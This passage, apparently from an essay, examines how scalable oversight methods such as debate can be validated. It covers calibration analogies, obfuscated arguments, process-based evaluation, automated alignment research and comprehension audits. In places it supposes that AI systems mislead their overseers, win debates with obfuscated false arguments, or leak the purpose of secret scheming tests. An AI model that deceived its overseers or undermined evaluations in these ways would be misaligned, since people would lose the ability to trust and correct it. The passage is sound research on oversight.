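Science has faced a similar circular problem before. Checking a thermometer's accuracy requires knowing the true temperature, which itself requires a thermometer. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got around this problem in the 1840s. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, which is a weaker standard than correctness. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures, where those made of different kinds of glass gave different readings. Air thermometers did much better, even when he varied the density of the air.

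Checking for this kind of agreement can rule out a bad instrument even when no one knows the right reading. It can't prove that the remaining instrument is right. In Chang's account, scientists improved their standards gradually, each time relying on an imperfect earlier one. Researchers can test oversight methods the same way. If a debate reaches a different verdict when the debaters swap sides or another model acts as judge, the method is flawed, whatever the true answer is.

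But physicists measuring temperature had advantages that oversight lacks. They had fixed points, such as boiling water, that anyone could reproduce, and mercury has no incentive to mislead, as an AI system might. They also had decades to correct their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues make a related point about the luminiferous aether, a medium that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected the error. Errors are harder to correct this way in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, and they think alignment research faces a further problem, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

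That objection applies more to conduct than to skill. A company that overrates a system's engineering designs will usually find out when it tests the prototypes, but if it overrates the honesty of the system running its research, it may find out too late to do anything.

### Extrapolating from tasks that experts can check

In sandwiching experiments, experts or an answer key settle who was right, which gives researchers a reference for tracking trends. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose plotting the agent score difference against the agents' persuasiveness to see whether a method favours truth more or less strongly as agents improve. The upward trend for debate is encouraging, though they say it is not guaranteed to hold for superhuman models.

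A smooth trend can also mean that the tasks were too easy for the main weakness to appear. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, worries about obfuscated arguments, which are false cases too intricate for an honest debater to expose. In an online comment, he writes that experiments since the original work on the problem have lacked the statistical power to detect it. If it arose in 2% of debates, an experiment with 100 questions would contain about two examples, and the judge's accuracy would look almost normal. The problem may not arise at all on school mathematics.

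Researchers would have to look for failures by choosing tasks where an honest debater is likely to struggle. Irving says he and his collaborators hope to build more datasets of this kind and run more debates with human participants. If a method kept working on the tasks most likely to break it, extrapolating from those results to superhuman tasks would be much more reasonable than extrapolating from an average over easy tasks.

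### Judging the process instead of the output

In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can examine the book or consider who wrote it and how. Most people have to rely mainly on the authors' credentials, which usually works. If people could evaluate an oversight method as a process, they might not have to check its verdicts on superhuman tasks.

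Researchers can get some evidence about a process without grading its outputs one by one. For example, they can inspect how a model was trained, or prove that an honest debater always has a winning strategy under stated assumptions. The agent score difference is also partly this kind of evidence, since it measures whether a method rewards honesty.

But most trust in a process comes from a record of outputs that someone has checked. Readers trust physicists' textbooks because other physicists have found and corrected errors in earlier ones. Carlsmith also notes that we often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and that similar evidence may be harder to get for AI. Evaluating the process therefore moves the check to another time or task, which is valuable but still requires extrapolation.

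He is more optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science and has experiments that can go wrong, than about automating conceptual research. People have a good record of evaluating empirical work, so he thinks they could automate it first and use the extra labour to test methods such as scalable oversight. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people can often judge it only by thinking about it, and they disagree about what is good.

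The two Anthropic studies fit the empirical half of this plan quite well. The difficulty is deciding what the experiments imply for a system unlike those tested. Even the most empirical programme ends with this conceptual decision.

### How much research to hand over

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. One of their reasons is that training for human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent's drafts contain 100 errors and reviewers catch 80 of them. If training eliminates those 80, reviewers will find nothing wrong with later drafts, which still contain 20 errors.

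Some of the remaining errors may also be ones that no human would make. For example, an agent might name the file for a secret test `scheming_test.py`, revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Bowkis and colleagues say developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to hard tasks, or use scalable oversight to get better verdicts on those. They consider neither remedy ready, and say that existing protocols such as debate lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

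Irving is one of that paper's authors, but he is far from the most pessimistic person in the field. In August 2026 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, for 90 minutes at a conference. According to *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), each began by naming beliefs the other might reject, and the other raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superhuman AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

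The two positions imply different uses for the same experiment. If Irving is right, a test that exposes obfuscated arguments is a step towards a protocol that can handle them. For someone who shares Yudkowsky's view, passing every available test doesn't justify going ahead with a protocol, because the institutions interpreting the results aren't competent to do so. More data on PGR or the agent score difference won't settle this disagreement, which is largely about what to infer beyond the data.

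In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed limiting the problem by requiring people to keep understanding the work. In their *comprehension audit*, independent auditors select a piece of research, such as a new training recipe, and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI assistance. Together, the contributors must show a thorough understanding of its design, its behaviour and how they carried it out, and good familiarity with the findings. If they fail, they must stop developing it, and stop any release that depends on it, until they have corrected the failure. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to roll back earlier releases.

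This avoids relying on AI to check AI, because the auditors judge people, and an expert can usually tell in conversation whether a colleague understands something. Auditing a sample is enough to find a widespread problem. If contributors don't understand 10% of their projects, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one of these. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people who know they may be audited to check AI work more carefully, and cite experimental evidence from 1996 that people who feel accountable for decisions do so.

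However, people can understand a piece of research very well and still be wrong about it, as the physicists who believed in the aether were. The audits also don't require contributors to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands, so a team could pass without knowing whether its model is honest. If the research becomes too difficult for any contributor to explain, they will fail every audit, and the company will have to give up the work or lower the standard.
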